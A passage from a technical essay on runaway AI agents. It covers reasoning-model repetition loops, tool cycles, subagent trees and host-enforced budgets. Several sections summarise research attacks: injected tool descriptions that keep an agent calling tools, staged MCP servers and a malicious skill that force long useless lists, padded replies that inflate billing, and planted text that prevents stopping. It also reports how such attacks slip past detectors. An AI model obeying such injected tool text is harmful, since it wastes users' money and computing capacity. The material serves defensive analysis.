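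A slower fall gives an intermediate case. If *p*<sub>*k*</sub> = 1/(*k* + 1), the chances of stopping are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The chance that a run is still going after *k* steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *k*/(*k* + 1), which equals 1/(*k* + 1). Every run therefore ends, but 1 in 100 is still going after 99 steps and 1 in 1,000 after 999. These very long runs are just common enough to make the average length infinite, so a guarantee that a run will eventually end does little to limit the bill.

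Du and colleagues also prove that text generated by a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, always ends. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which keeps its internal values within fixed bounds however long the text becomes. The probability of generating the token that ends the text therefore never falls below some positive minimum. But that minimum may be tiny. If it were one in a billion, the text could average a billion tokens.

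The proof also assumes that the host draws from all tokens, but many hosts discard the unlikely ones first. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) constructs a model, of an older type than the Transformer, in which the ending token always ranks last. The model's text is certain to end if the host draws from every token, but it never ends if the host drops even the lowest-ranked one.

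These proofs are about tokens in a text, not steps in an agent's run. The chance of stopping at each step could well fall during a run, as the context fills with requests for more work and examples of the agent doing it. Xu and colleagues measured only the total length of runs, so their results do not show whether this happens.

### Repetition inside one model call

The best evidence that continuing can make a model more likely to continue comes from repetition within a single reply. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach the maximum length. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a reply as looping if a sequence of 30 text units appeared at least 20 times.

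Looping depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of replies and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Looping also increased on harder problems. OpenThinker3, a small model, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

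Pipis and colleagues trace this partly to what a model fails to learn. Suppose the training examples make progress 70% of the time and return to earlier steps 30% of the time. If the model hasn't learned which of five possible next steps is right, it spreads the 70% among them, at 14% each. Going back is then the most likely single choice at 30%, so a model that always picks the most likely token goes back every time. Once it starts to repeat a passage, it grows more confident in repeating it. Higher temperatures break the cycle, but replies stay longer than necessary because the model still hasn't learned which step is right.

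Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that when a loop begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero, and its internal states become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Loops of repeated sentences usually start when the model can't solve the problem but doesn't give up, and they often begin with words such as "But" or "Wait". The model repeats the same ideas in different words before it repeats the exact wording.

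Duan and colleagues measured how often models loop using LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% to 7% of the problems, and the worst open model looped on 62%. The Claude and Gemini models never looped on two ordinary sets of hard questions. Duan and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, but Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less.

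Raising the token limit does not necessarily stop a loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), two models with 26 and 31 billion parameters looped on three prompts known to cause trouble, and doubling the limit from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens did not stop the loops.

An agent's step cap counts a looping reply as one step, however many times the passage repeats, so the host needs a separate limit on the length of each reply. If the host treats the cut-off reply as an error and tries again, the model's repetition can lead to an unbounded retry loop in the program.

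### Training models to stop

Developers have had considerable success training this kind of repetition away. A method from the model developer Liquid AI finds the exact token at which a loop begins and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that point. According to *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, the method cut the rate of looping on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model.

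*Jais 3* (2026) describes the same method on a much larger scale, in six Arabic-centered models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Earlier training on example conversations had raised their average loop rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. The developers then collected 10,000 to 12,000 cases per model, each pairing the token that began a loop with better alternatives. Training raised the score of each alternative until it exceeded the looping token's score by a set margin, and penalized changes to the scores of all other tokens. The average loop rate fell to 1.2%.

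The developers next used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training favors those with high scores. A mathematics or coding answer that hit the length limit scored zero. The loop rate fell again, to 0.6%. For the largest model, it fell from 5.4% to 1.9% and then to 0.8%.

The tests used low temperatures, at which loops are most common, so the rates may be even lower at recommended settings. A weakness is that the study used the same detector to choose the training cases and score the results, so loops it can't recognize would be missing from both. But the 7-billion-parameter model gained about two points on Arabic benchmarks, which suggests that the method did more than hide the loops from the detector.

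Teaching an agent when its task is done is a different problem from teaching it not to repeat itself. Repeating the same sentence hundreds of times is nearly always wrong, so a simple program can identify bad examples. But whether an agent should make one more search depends on the task, and training it to stop sooner may produce more runs like the one that ended after a hypothesis. The Jais prompts were single questions, mostly in mathematics and code, and do not show whether the models would end a long run at the right time.

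### A completion check that the model does not control

If the model is poor at judging when a task is finished, the obvious remedy is to let the host program decide instead. When the task is to fix failing tests, the host can run the tests itself. Other tasks allow similar checks, such as whether a file exists in the right format or whether a calculated result satisfies an equation.

A check that only prevents the model from stopping too early makes runs longer, as in Anthropic's example of a web page that must score 90. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a check of this kind, which requires evidence of completion, and it reduced unsupported early stops from 40 in 66 runs to none. To shorten runs, the host has to apply a completion check after every step and end the run as soon as the check passes, even if the model has requested another tool call.

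Xu and colleagues proposed two defenses but tested neither. One is an isolated program that compares the agent's view of its progress with objective criteria before the run may continue. The other keeps the user's instructions separate from retrieved material and gives less weight to claims about progress in that material.

A second model is a weaker judge than a test. If the judge reads the same web pages as the agent, the same planted text may sway it. The host can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the user's request and the draft answer. Asking a model to spot the attack did not work well in 2024. When Zhang and colleagues asked models whether an instruction would deliberately cause a malfunction, the models flagged none of the loop instructions shown alone and 20% of those shown within a full request.

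Many tasks have no objective check for completion. No test can establish that a codebase is good enough, that a literature search has found everything important or that a historical account is complete. Termination poisoning works best on these same tasks, so objective checks are unavailable where agents most need them.

An agent that can always tell whether its task is finished could still loop forever. If it is asked to fix a test that no edit can make pass, it will correctly conclude after every attempt that the task is unfinished. To stop, it would also have to recognize that more work is useless.

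## Loops induced by tools

An agent can also loop because of how its tools interact. The model chooses its next action partly from a tool's reply, which may include missing items or a suggested next step. If the first tool's reply leads the model to call a second tool, and the second tool's reply leads it back to the first, the agent repeats the same calls even though each one is a sensible response to the previous reply.

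This is arguably the main danger, because hardly anyone can notice the circle in advance. A developer who tests one tool alone will find nothing wrong, since the fault exists only in the combination. A server receives only the requests addressed to it. An analyser such as IAL-Scan reads the host's code, which shows an ordinary cycle of model calls and tool calls but not the text that the tools will return. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of tools. An agent with 44 tools has 946 pairs of tools and 26,488 possible circles of three, and users add tools and developers reword them without retesting the rest.

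### Two honest tools that form a circle

*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defines a cycle as a chain of calls in which a tool's description or output leads to the next call, and which eventually returns to a tool the agent has already used. In a self-loop, a tool's output leads the agent to call the same tool again, as when a search always reports one more page of results. A multi-step cycle passes through several tools before it returns to the first. A scope-expanding loop widens the task by adding subtasks, such as checking unusual cases or comparing other approaches, and the last subtask leads back to the start. This kind is probably the hardest to recognize because the agent produces new material on every pass.

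Tools can induce a loop without anyone intending harm. Suppose an office assistant has one tool for reserving meeting rooms and another for confirming who will attend. The room tool requires a headcount, so it rejects a reservation until the attendees have confirmed. The attendance tool includes a location in its messages, so it rejects a request until a room is reserved. The agent tries to reserve a room and gets an error message instructing it to confirm the attendees first. It then tries to confirm them and gets an error message instructing it to reserve a room first. Both messages correctly state the problem and how to fix it. But both calls failed, so nothing outside the agent's context has changed, and its third step repeats the first.

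This resembles a deadlock, in which two programs each wait for the other and neither can proceed. Deadlocked programs usually sit idle and use few resources, but the agent keeps running, and every round costs money. If its context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 500 per step, a successful booking in three steps reads 16,500 input tokens. If the agent instead loops until a 50-step cap ends the run, it reads 862,500, an amplification factor of 52.

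A good model would probably notice the contradiction after a round or two and ask the user for help. The contradiction is harder to notice if the loop involves five tools instead of two, or if each error message includes a new reference number, so that no two look alike. Someone who sees both messages can easily fix the problem by changing either tool to accept a provisional entry.

Standard practice keeps such a loop going. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, recommends that hosts pass errors of this kind to the model so that it can correct itself and retry, which is usually good advice. The same document suggests that when a temporary object such as a shopping basket has expired, the tool should say so, so that the model can create a new one. An agent whose steps took longer than the basket lasted would create one basket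 after another.

### Fourteen tools that lead back to each other

Lee and colleagues built such loops on purpose, using 14 tools with very simple code. Three require the agent to repeat text and then make another call with more repetition. Five act as stages of a review, and the last stage sends the agent back to the first. The other six add side tasks, such as collecting historical background, and then restart the list. The researchers placed these tools among ordinary ones and compared token use on the same questions with and without the added tools.

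The first agent simply alternated between reasoning and tool calls. For each question, it had 100 ordinary tools drawn at random from a large collection. Six open models attempted competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). The added tools raised token use in all 18 combinations of model and test, by factors of 1.04 to 14.59.

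On GPQA Diamond, five of the six models lost at most eight percentage points of accuracy while using 2.5 to 11 times as many tokens. A company that monitored only its agent's answers might not notice the problem for some time. The sixth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 70% to 27%. On HumanEval, three models lost most of their accuracy: GLM-4.7 fell from 41% to 9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 from 32% to 7%, and Qwen3-Coder from 30% to 3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents either used up their budget before finishing or broke a correct program during the forced revisions. Even without the added tools, the models scored only 20% to 77% on HumanEval, which models of that generation normally solve almost completely, so the simple agent seems to have handled programming badly already.

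The second agent was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in practical use, which had 44 ordinary tools. Lee and colleagues gave it seven programming problems that all five models could solve in a standard installation.

| Model | Tokens, ordinary tools | Tokens, 14 tools added | Amplification, tokens | Amplification, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 10.4 |
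| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 7.1 |

Several runs produced no answer and ended only when they exhausted their budget, so the largest factors partly reflect the size of that budget. On five of the seven problems, MiniMax-M2 used between 8.10 and 8.13 million tokens and took about 3,000 seconds, which is hard to explain unless all five runs hit the same limit. The factor for such a run is the limit divided by the normal token count. It was 219 on a problem that normally took 36,936 tokens and 610 on one that normally took 13,324. A tighter limit would have reduced both factors. The limits here were very loose, allowing a session to last 1,000 turns, each with chains of up to 20 tool calls. GLM-4.6's average is high because of three problems, on one of which it used 123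 million tokens. On the other four, its factors were between 7 and 12.

When Lee and colleagues gave the simple agent 100 ordinary tools alongside the 14 added ones, it used about as many tokens as with the 14 alone, or more, in most combinations of model and test. On HumanEval, for example, GLM-4.7 used 7.6 times its normal number of tokens with the 14 tools alone and 14.6 times with all 114. Lee and colleagues suspect that ordinary calls break up the repetition and make the loop less obvious, but they did not test this explanation.

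Making the models less wordy did not eliminate the loops either. The NoWait method prevents a model from producing words such as "wait", "however" and "verify", which often begin another round of reasoning. On AIME, DeepSeek-V3.2 used 15.4 times its normal number of tokens with NoWait and 9.0 times without it. In other cases the factor fell, but loops remained in every model. These tools increase the number of steps, and NoWait can shorten a step but has no direct effect on how many there are.

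The experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a circle of tools can keep an agent looping for a very long time once the agent is following it. This is narrower than their conclusion that loops can arise from the combination of tools alone. The booking tools only report facts, and the agent infers what to do next, but the 14 added tools insistently instruct the agent to make the next call. These instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection, which works because the model obeys text it should only read. Termination poisoning exploits the same weakness. The experiment doesn't show how often tools without such instructions would lead an agent into a loop.

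### An answer withheld until the last call

A tool can also prolong a run without circular instructions, by withholding its result. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary MCP servers so that each returned its answer only after the agent had completed a set number of stages. At every stage the agent had to supply a long, useless list, and it had to repeat the stage if it abbreviated the list. After the last stage, the server returned its normal answer, so the user received a correct result and had little reason to suspect anything.

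The host limits how many tokens a model may write in one reply, to 16,384 in these experiments. An attack that only lengthens one reply can't make the model write more than this. If the tool requires *n* calls and the limit is *M* tokens, the agent can write up to *nM* tokens over those calls, or 98,304 for the six calls used in the experiments. Averages for the six models on two sets of tasks ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens, or 58% to 92% of the maximum.

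These figures include only what the model writes. Each list also stays in the context, so the model rereads one list at the second call, two at the third, and so on, for a total of 21 rereadings by the time it gives its final answer.

The best-known result is a 658-fold increase in tokens per request, from 87 to 57,255, for Mistral Large on a set of tasks called BFCL. That was the lowest of the twelve averages under attack, but the factor was the highest because the model normally used so few tokens. ByteDance's Seed model used the most tokens on the same tasks, 90,298, but it normally used 950, so its factor was only 95. The tens of thousands of additional tokens matter more to whoever pays the bill than the factors do, and they varied far less.

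Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the long chain occurred and the final answer was correct. Success rates ranged from 76% to 96%, compared with 84% to 100% correct answers from the unaltered servers. The altered text came from an automated search that made small edits and kept those that lengthened runs. Handwritten versions also produced long runs, with averages of 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, but succeeded less often. The attack can also slow service for other users, since a machine running it processed unrelated requests at roughly half the usual speed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the long contexts, which at their peak occupied 35% to 74% of the graphics memory set aside for contexts, compared with less than 1% in most normal runs.

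Most of the defenses that Zhou and colleagues tried failed. A filter for text that a language model rates as improbable missed the altered replies, which scored within the range of ordinary tool descriptions. The model caught fewer than 3% of the attacks when asked to judge its own behavior, and so did each of two models trained to recognize unsafe content when given the whole run. These checks had little to detect, since a list of numbers isn't unsafe and the agent appeared to be following a legitimate procedure. Caps on tokens and tool calls did limit the cost. Zhou and colleagues count this as only a partial success because the attack adapted to each cap and used most of what it allowed, but the caps would still work for a user who set them to control spending.

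The chain is designed to be finite, because each accepted list reduces the number of stages left. But that number is a proper loop variant only if the agent keeps supplying complete lists. A rejected list leaves the stage number unchanged, so a model that always abbreviated its lists could retry the same stage forever. The product *nM* limits the cost only if *n* includes these retries and something outside the server limits them.

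### Tool results that the user pays for repeatedly

An attacker can run up charges through rereading alone, which Zhou and colleagues left out of their count. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who installs nothing and instead takes control of the replies from an ordinary document service that the user set up long ago. Each reply looks plausible but contains extra text and a reason to request the next page. The host keeps the reply, and the provider charges for it again at every later step.

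In a small test of this effect, a GPT-5.5 agent had to search three pages of a document service. Adding 400 tokens of padding to only the first reply made each later call read about 405 more tokens than normal. When every reply contained the padding, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The excess disappeared when the host removed the padding before passing the reply on. The agent completed the task in all eight runs. In the cost formula for long runs, the attacker controls *a*, the number of tokens that each step adds.

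Across 243 larger runs with six model families, total input reached up to 14,293 times that of the run's first call. This ratio compares a whole run with one call rather than with a normal run, so it isn't an amplification factor in the usual sense. By the same measure, an ordinary 100-step run that starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step would reach 2,080 without an attacker. In a fairer comparison, which limited attacked and normal runs to the same four turns, the attacked runs cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the normal ones. Padding adds little to a short run. The expensive runs were those in which the agent kept going, and they cost up to $3.40 each.

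Deleting old results is a poor solution, because later steps may depend on them. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 attempts with each of two providers when the host deleted those results. When a fixed program instead replaced each old result with a short list of its facts, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On tasks with padded replies, keeping all results in full cost 21% to 30% more than summarizing them this way.

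Zhang, Xia and colleagues also replayed 41 recorded attacks against four limits in the host: context size, context growth, number of tool calls and total spending. Together the limits stopped all 41 attacks, but the middle setting of the tool-call limit also interrupted all 60 legitimate 8-to-12-step workflows they tested it on.

### The same method on a working agent

Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with prepared tool results, so it is unclear how much of the effect would occur in a real product. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar staged procedure on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its users can install skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts often written by strangers. The test used a malicious skill that required two to five stages, each with a list of 50 to 2,000 numbers. Costs in the table are at list prices, with no discount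 for cached tokens.

| Model | Cost of a normal request | Highest cost with the skill | Amplification, input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 4.30 to 16.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 3.79 to 5.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.74 to 2.87 |

These factors are far below 658, partly because the models found a shortcut. Writing out five lists of 2,000 numbers would take at least 10,000 tokens, but Gemini wrote only 1,273 in its whole run because it wrote part of a list and then made a script to generate the rest. DeepSeek used a script almost from the start, and its cost barely changed as the lists grew longer. Output rose by a factor of at most 15.6, compared with at least 65.5 in the simulator. Most of the remaining cost came from rereading the context at each stage. A simulated agent without a general-purpose scripting tool cannot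 take this shortcut, so simulations may exaggerate the effect of this kind of attack.

Normal token use was also higher, because OpenClaw includes the instructions for every enabled skill in every model call. Even a simple request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. This higher baseline makes the amplification factor smaller without reducing the number of tokens the attack uses. Harmless skills also add tokens at every step, whether or not the agent uses them.

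With the most demanding version of the skill, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context, OpenClaw compacted it, and the run ended without the expected answer. The request cost five times as much as a normal one. A chain that looks finite in the attacker's design can therefore fail when it reaches a real agent's limits.

Whether a user would notice the repeated calls depends on the interface. A chat window may show them, while a terminal may show only reassuring progress messages, which the skill can specify. A scheduled job may show nothing until someone reads the logs or the bill. In one run with Gemini, the staged procedure added 56 seconds.

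### Malicious tools and honest ones

All four studies measure the effects of a hostile tool. The attacker must either get someone to install the tool or take control of a service already in use, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues state that they do not estimate how often this happens. An attacker with that access could often do worse than waste tokens, for example by falsifying the data the agent relies on. Choosing tools carefully would reduce both risks, but it would not prevent loops between benign tools.

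Evidence about non-malicious tools is thin, since none of the studies counts loops among them. Lee and colleagues report that on very hard programming problems, models sometimes entered long loops even without the 14 added tools. They excluded such problems to isolate the effect of the attack. These cases show that loops can occur by accident, but the models' judgement may have caused them rather than the tools.

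A clearer case appears in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), which lets a server answer a tool call with a request for more input. The host then collects the input and sends the same call again. The protocol sets no limit on the number of rounds, and if part of the information is missing, the server should request it again rather than return an error.

The MCP project's software kit for Python ties each answer to the exact wording of the question, so that a server doesn't accept an answer to an outdated question. The kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, warns developers not to put a timestamp or a live exchange rate in the question. Otherwise, the wording would change every round, and the server would treat each answer as outdated and ask again. This self-loop can occur even when the host and the server follow the rules and the agent's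 model makes no mistake. By default, the kit stops the loop after 10 rounds. A step cap would not stop it, because all the rounds take place inside a single tool call.

### What MCP requires of hosts

The specification requires servers to limit the rate at which they accept tool calls, but this slows a loop without ending it. A server that accepts one call a minute still accepts 1,440 a day. The specification also recommends that hosts set timeouts on tool calls, log tool use and let a person refuse a call. A timeout wouldn't break the booking circle, since each call returns promptly with an error. A person watching the run could break it, but many agents run unattended. The rules on tools include no limit on how many times a host may call a tool in one run, so a host could follow all of them and still repeat the booking circle indefinitely.

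The specification does recommend such a limit in one place, its page on sampling. Sampling lets a server ask the host's model to generate text, and the server can supply tools for the model to use. The page recommends that both sides "implement iteration limits for tool loops". However, the project now lists sampling as deprecated, and the main rules on tool calls have no equivalent recommendation.

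When Zhang, Xia and colleagues reported their attack, the maintainers of the Python kit closed the report and replied that the host application has to limit how tool results re-enter the context. They have a good argument, since only the host can count every step and has access to the user's budget. But it also means that users can't tell from MCP support whether an agent will stop.

It is unclear how many hosts set their own limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues read the full code of 95 public MCP projects, but these were servers and the software that carries messages to them, not hosts. They found a relevant safeguard in 17 of the projects, and only one of those limited cost.

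## Agents that start other agents without limit

Some tools are agents, which may start more agents. If nothing limits this, the system's design is at fault, because the number of agents can keep growing even when each one makes sensible decisions about its own task and finishes on time.

### Agents that pass work back and forth

In a delegation cycle, agent A hands a task to agent B, and B hands it back to A. Suppose a company's billing agent must pass technical problems to the support agent, which must pass refund requests to billing. A customer who wants a refund because of a technical fault fits both rules, so the two agents can exchange the case indefinitely while each follows its instructions.

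If a billing agent and a support agent keep handing work to each other, a depth limit stops them only when each agent waits for the other's answer. Each request then starts a new agent one level deeper, so a limit of five levels ends the chain after five handovers. In other designs, an agent transfers the whole conversation and finishes. The depth never increases because no agent is waiting, so only a limit on transfers, steps, time or spending ends the exchange.

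Agents can also keep talking without handing over any task. Two agents that must answer every message they receive will keep answering each other, even when they have only thanks left to send. Email had this problem decades ago, when automatic out-of-office replies answered one another. Mail programs can now mark automatic messages so that other programs don't reply to them.

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, has a similar way to stop. When a subagent reports back after its parent has already sent the final answer, the parent should respond with a special code that means "no reply", according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. This works only if the model uses the code, so it isn't an effective bound.

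### How fast a tree of agents grows

The number of agents can also grow without any of them repeating work or returning to an earlier agent. The first agent divides its task among several subagents, each of which divides its part again. If every agent starts *b* subagents and there are *d* levels below the first agent, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*<sup>2</sup> + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup>

| Depth | Agents if each starts 2 | Agents if each starts 5 | Agents if each starts 20 |
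|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 2 | 7 | 31 | 421 |
| 3 | 15 | 156 | 8,421 |
| 4 | 31 | 781 | 168,421 |
| 5 | 63 | 3,906 | 3,368,421 |

If each agent starts *b* subagents, each extra level multiplies the total number of agents by roughly *b*. When *b* is five, about four-fifths of the agents are on the lowest level.

A large tree of agents isn't necessarily a mistake. If the task is to read 10,000 pages, and any agent with more than 20 pages splits them equally among five subagents, the parts shrink to 16 pages at depth 4 and the job ends after using 781 agents. The number of pages per agent is a loop variant, since it falls at every level and splitting stops when it is 20 or fewer. An instruction to investigate every question that comes up has no such variant, because one answer can raise several new questions.

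A depth limit alone does not bound the total number of agents. König's lemma implies that a tree that grows forever must contain either an endless chain of agents or a single agent that starts subagents forever. A depth limit rules out only the chain. Also capping each agent's steps makes the tree finite, but it can still be very large. If each agent may take 50 steps and start one subagent per step, depth 2 allows 2,551 agents and depth 3 allows 127,551.

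Limiting how many agents can be open at once doesn't limit the total number either, because a new agent can start whenever another finishes. With a cap of six, 360 subagents could run in eight hours if each took eight minutes. The cap limits the rate of spending, which at least gives a person more time to notice.

A limit on how many agents can run at once can also deadlock a tree of agents if the host counts agents that are only waiting. If the limit is six and a chain of six agents has reached it, a subagent requested by the last agent can't start until one of the six finishes, but none of them can finish until that subagent does. The host can avoid this by refusing the request instead of queueing it, or by not counting waiting agents.

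### When a tree stops growing by itself

Without a limit, the number of agents in a run depends on how often agents delegate. Suppose each agent splits its task between two subagents with probability *p*, and otherwise does the work itself. Each agent then starts *m* = 2*p* subagents on average, and the levels of the tree contain an average of 1, *m*, *m*<sup>2</sup>, … agents. If *m* is below 1, these averages add up to 1/(1 − *m*). At *p* = 0.45, for example, the average run has 10 agents.

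Let *q* be the chance that the tree eventually stops growing. This happens if the first agent does the work itself, or if it splits the task and the trees under both subagents stop:

*q* = (1 − *p*) + *pq*<sup>2</sup>

The solutions are 1 and (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the chance that a run ends is the smaller of the two. At *p* = 0.6, that chance is two-thirds, so one run in three would grow forever. A few words in the agents' instructions might raise *p* from 0.45 to 0.6, and most test runs would still end normally.

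Real agents probably differ from this model because their subtasks usually get smaller, which should make agents less likely to split them again. The danger is greater when the instructions encourage agents to delegate even small tasks.

OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a version of Codex that starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, reports that a newer "proactive" mode gives the model a message that any earlier instruction requiring such a request "no longer applies". Vaughan blames this mode for a surge in token use described in a bug report, and advises against turning it on without a budget for the whole session.

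Users have a reason to want more delegation. *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026) describes a video game that Codex made from a prompt while running in a mode that uses subagents aggressively. The game was much better than the one Claude Fable 5 had made from the same prompt. This is only one comparison, and the two attempts differed in the model as well as in the use of subagents.

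### What current products allow

The version of Codex described in *Subagents* has a default maximum depth of 1, so the main agent can start subagents but they can't start their own. It also limits open agent threads to six by default. OpenAI advises users to keep the depth at 1 unless they specifically need recursion, because a higher limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out". It says the thread limit does not remove the cost risk of deeper recursion, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

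OpenAI's other settings focus more on how many agents run at once. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese edition of a newer sample configuration for Codex, lists a cap on open subagent threads but no depth setting. Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's service get a default limit of six subagents at once, not counting the main agent. OpenAI's guide to that feature describes no limit on depth or on the total number of subagents.

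Claude Code's subagents could not start other subagents until June 2026, according to the blog claudefa.st, which quotes a release note allowing up to five levels of nesting. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the cap of five as a starting point and asked users for feedback, so the number doesn't seem to come from a calculation of how large a tree of agents can safely grow.

When a Claude Code subagent reaches the depth limit, the host removes its tool for starting agents. Forks, which are subagents that continue from a copy of the parent's conversation, are an exception. They keep the tool, but calling it returns an error. Both methods enforce the limit, but a fork can waste steps by calling the tool again after an error.

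By default, OpenClaw lets agents nest to depth 5, allows each agent five active subagents, and runs at most eight agents at once. The limit of five, which OpenClaw presents as protection against runaway growth from a single agent, applies only to active subagents, so an agent can replace each one that finishes. Even without replacements, a full tree has 3,906 agents. If each ran for one minute, eight at a time, they would take about eight hours.

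A user who notices such a tree must be able to stop every agent in it. Ending only the first agent could leave its subagents running and starting more. OpenClaw therefore passes a cancellation to every descendant.

### What each subagent costs

Splitting a task among subagents can make it cheaper, because each one rereads a shorter context. In the earlier cost example, one agent read 10.4 million input tokens over 100 steps. Ten subagents taking 10 steps each would read 1.4 million in total, plus whatever the main agent read. This assumes that the work divides into independent parts. The saving is smaller if the subagents all have to read the same files, and OpenAI warns that runs with subagents use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs.

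The saving disappears if each subagent starts with a copy of a long conversation. With 100,000 tokens of copied history, the same ten subagents would read 10.9 million tokens, more than the single agent would. Caching would lower the price of the copied tokens, but the subagents would still read just as many.

In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user on OpenAI's forum described leaving Codex running overnight in a long-standing session and waking to find 4% of the usage allowance left. That session had run 360 subagents. A second computer with the same setup had run 352 from a new session, but the first computer used 2.6 times as much of the allowance. Another user had Codex examine its own source code and reported that subagents inherit most of the parent's conversation by default.

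This comparison of two runs is informal, and the same post's statement that the second computer used half as much doesn't quite match it. The comparison also doesn't establish that the 360 subagents were unnecessary. It does show that hundreds of subagents can run unattended in one night, and that their number alone doesn't determine the bill.

A commenter in the thread proposed a configuration with at most two open subagents and written instructions not to delegate recursively unless the user asks. The commenter pointed out that the host enforces the cap, whereas the rules about copying history are only advice to the model. The instruction against recursion is also advice, so it may make an agent less likely to delegate, but it can't guarantee that the tree of agents will stop growing.

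### One budget for the whole tree

Giving every agent its own budget does not limit a tree's total use, because a model can raise its total allowance by delegating. If each agent may use 100,000 tokens, a tree of 156 agents may use 15.6 million and a tree of 781 may use 78.1 million. Docker's *Budget*, part of the manual for the company's agent software, explains that with separate allowances, a run could use the maximum *N* times over by starting *N* subagents. Docker therefore charges every subagent in a session to the same budget.

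A shared budget limits the number of agents whatever the shape of the tree. If the budget is 500,000 tokens and every agent uses at least 5,000, at most 100 agents can finish their first model call before the budget runs out, whether they form a chain, a single broad level or anything in between. A depth limit still helps keep the work easy to follow, but the limit on the total number of agents no longer depends on it.

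Another method is for each agent to divide its remaining budget among its subagents. If an agent with *n* units uses one itself and divides the other *n* − 1 among its subagents, the whole tree can never use more than *n*, however many subagents it starts. If each agent instead copied its remaining budget to every subagent, the total could grow exponentially. With a divided budget, one subagent may run out while another has plenty left, unless the host collects and redistributes unused units.

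Codex gained a shared budget in June 2026. All the agents in a session draw tokens from it, as the developer rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)* explains. Undoing part of the conversation doesn't restore the tokens, because the model has already done the work. This keeps the remaining budget a proper loop variant. If undoing a step restored its tokens, agents could repeat and undo the same work forever without exhausting the budget.

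Starting a new session can still reset the count. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, notes that a copied Codex session gets a new budget. Docker's budgets also restart with each new session. An agent with command-line access might be able to launch such a session itself, and any agents started from it would then fall outside the original limit. To prevent this, the host has to block such launches or count their usage against the original budget.

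Agents that share a budget can also exceed it by more when many are running at once. Codex lets each active agent finish its current response after the budget runs out, so eight agents can exceed it by up to eight responses. A cap on simultaneous agents limits this excess.

The larger practical problem is that one subagent can use up the budget for the whole run. The others then stop in the middle of their tasks, and the agent that started them has no budget left to combine their results. Vaughan points out that Codex can't reserve 60% of the budget for the main task and 40% for checking. Docker comes closer, since its users can give groups of agents smaller budgets within the total.

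Docker sets no shared budget by default, and OpenAI describes the shared budget in Codex as under development and off by default.

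## Limits enforced outside the model

A shared budget stops a tree of agents because the host keeps the count and nothing the agents write can change it. The same reasoning suggests that only limits the model can't influence guarantee that a run will stop.

The main argument for enforcing limits outside the model is that they work whatever the cause of the loop. An agent may keep going because its code has no exit condition, its model misjudges the task, two tools send it back and forth, or its subagents multiply. A budget of one million tokens for the whole run stops the agent in every case, without anyone having to identify the fault. Other remedies work only against particular causes. Training a model to stop sooner doesn't fix two tools with contradictory requirements, and fixing the tools doesn't protect the agent from text planted on a web page to keep it running. The budget still works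 against planted text, because only the host can update the token count.

A limit reliably bounds a run only if the host counts every call and nothing inside the run can reset the count. Each thing counted must also finish and have a limit on the resources it uses. Most common limits fail at least one of these conditions, so it matters exactly what each one counts.

### What a step cap counts

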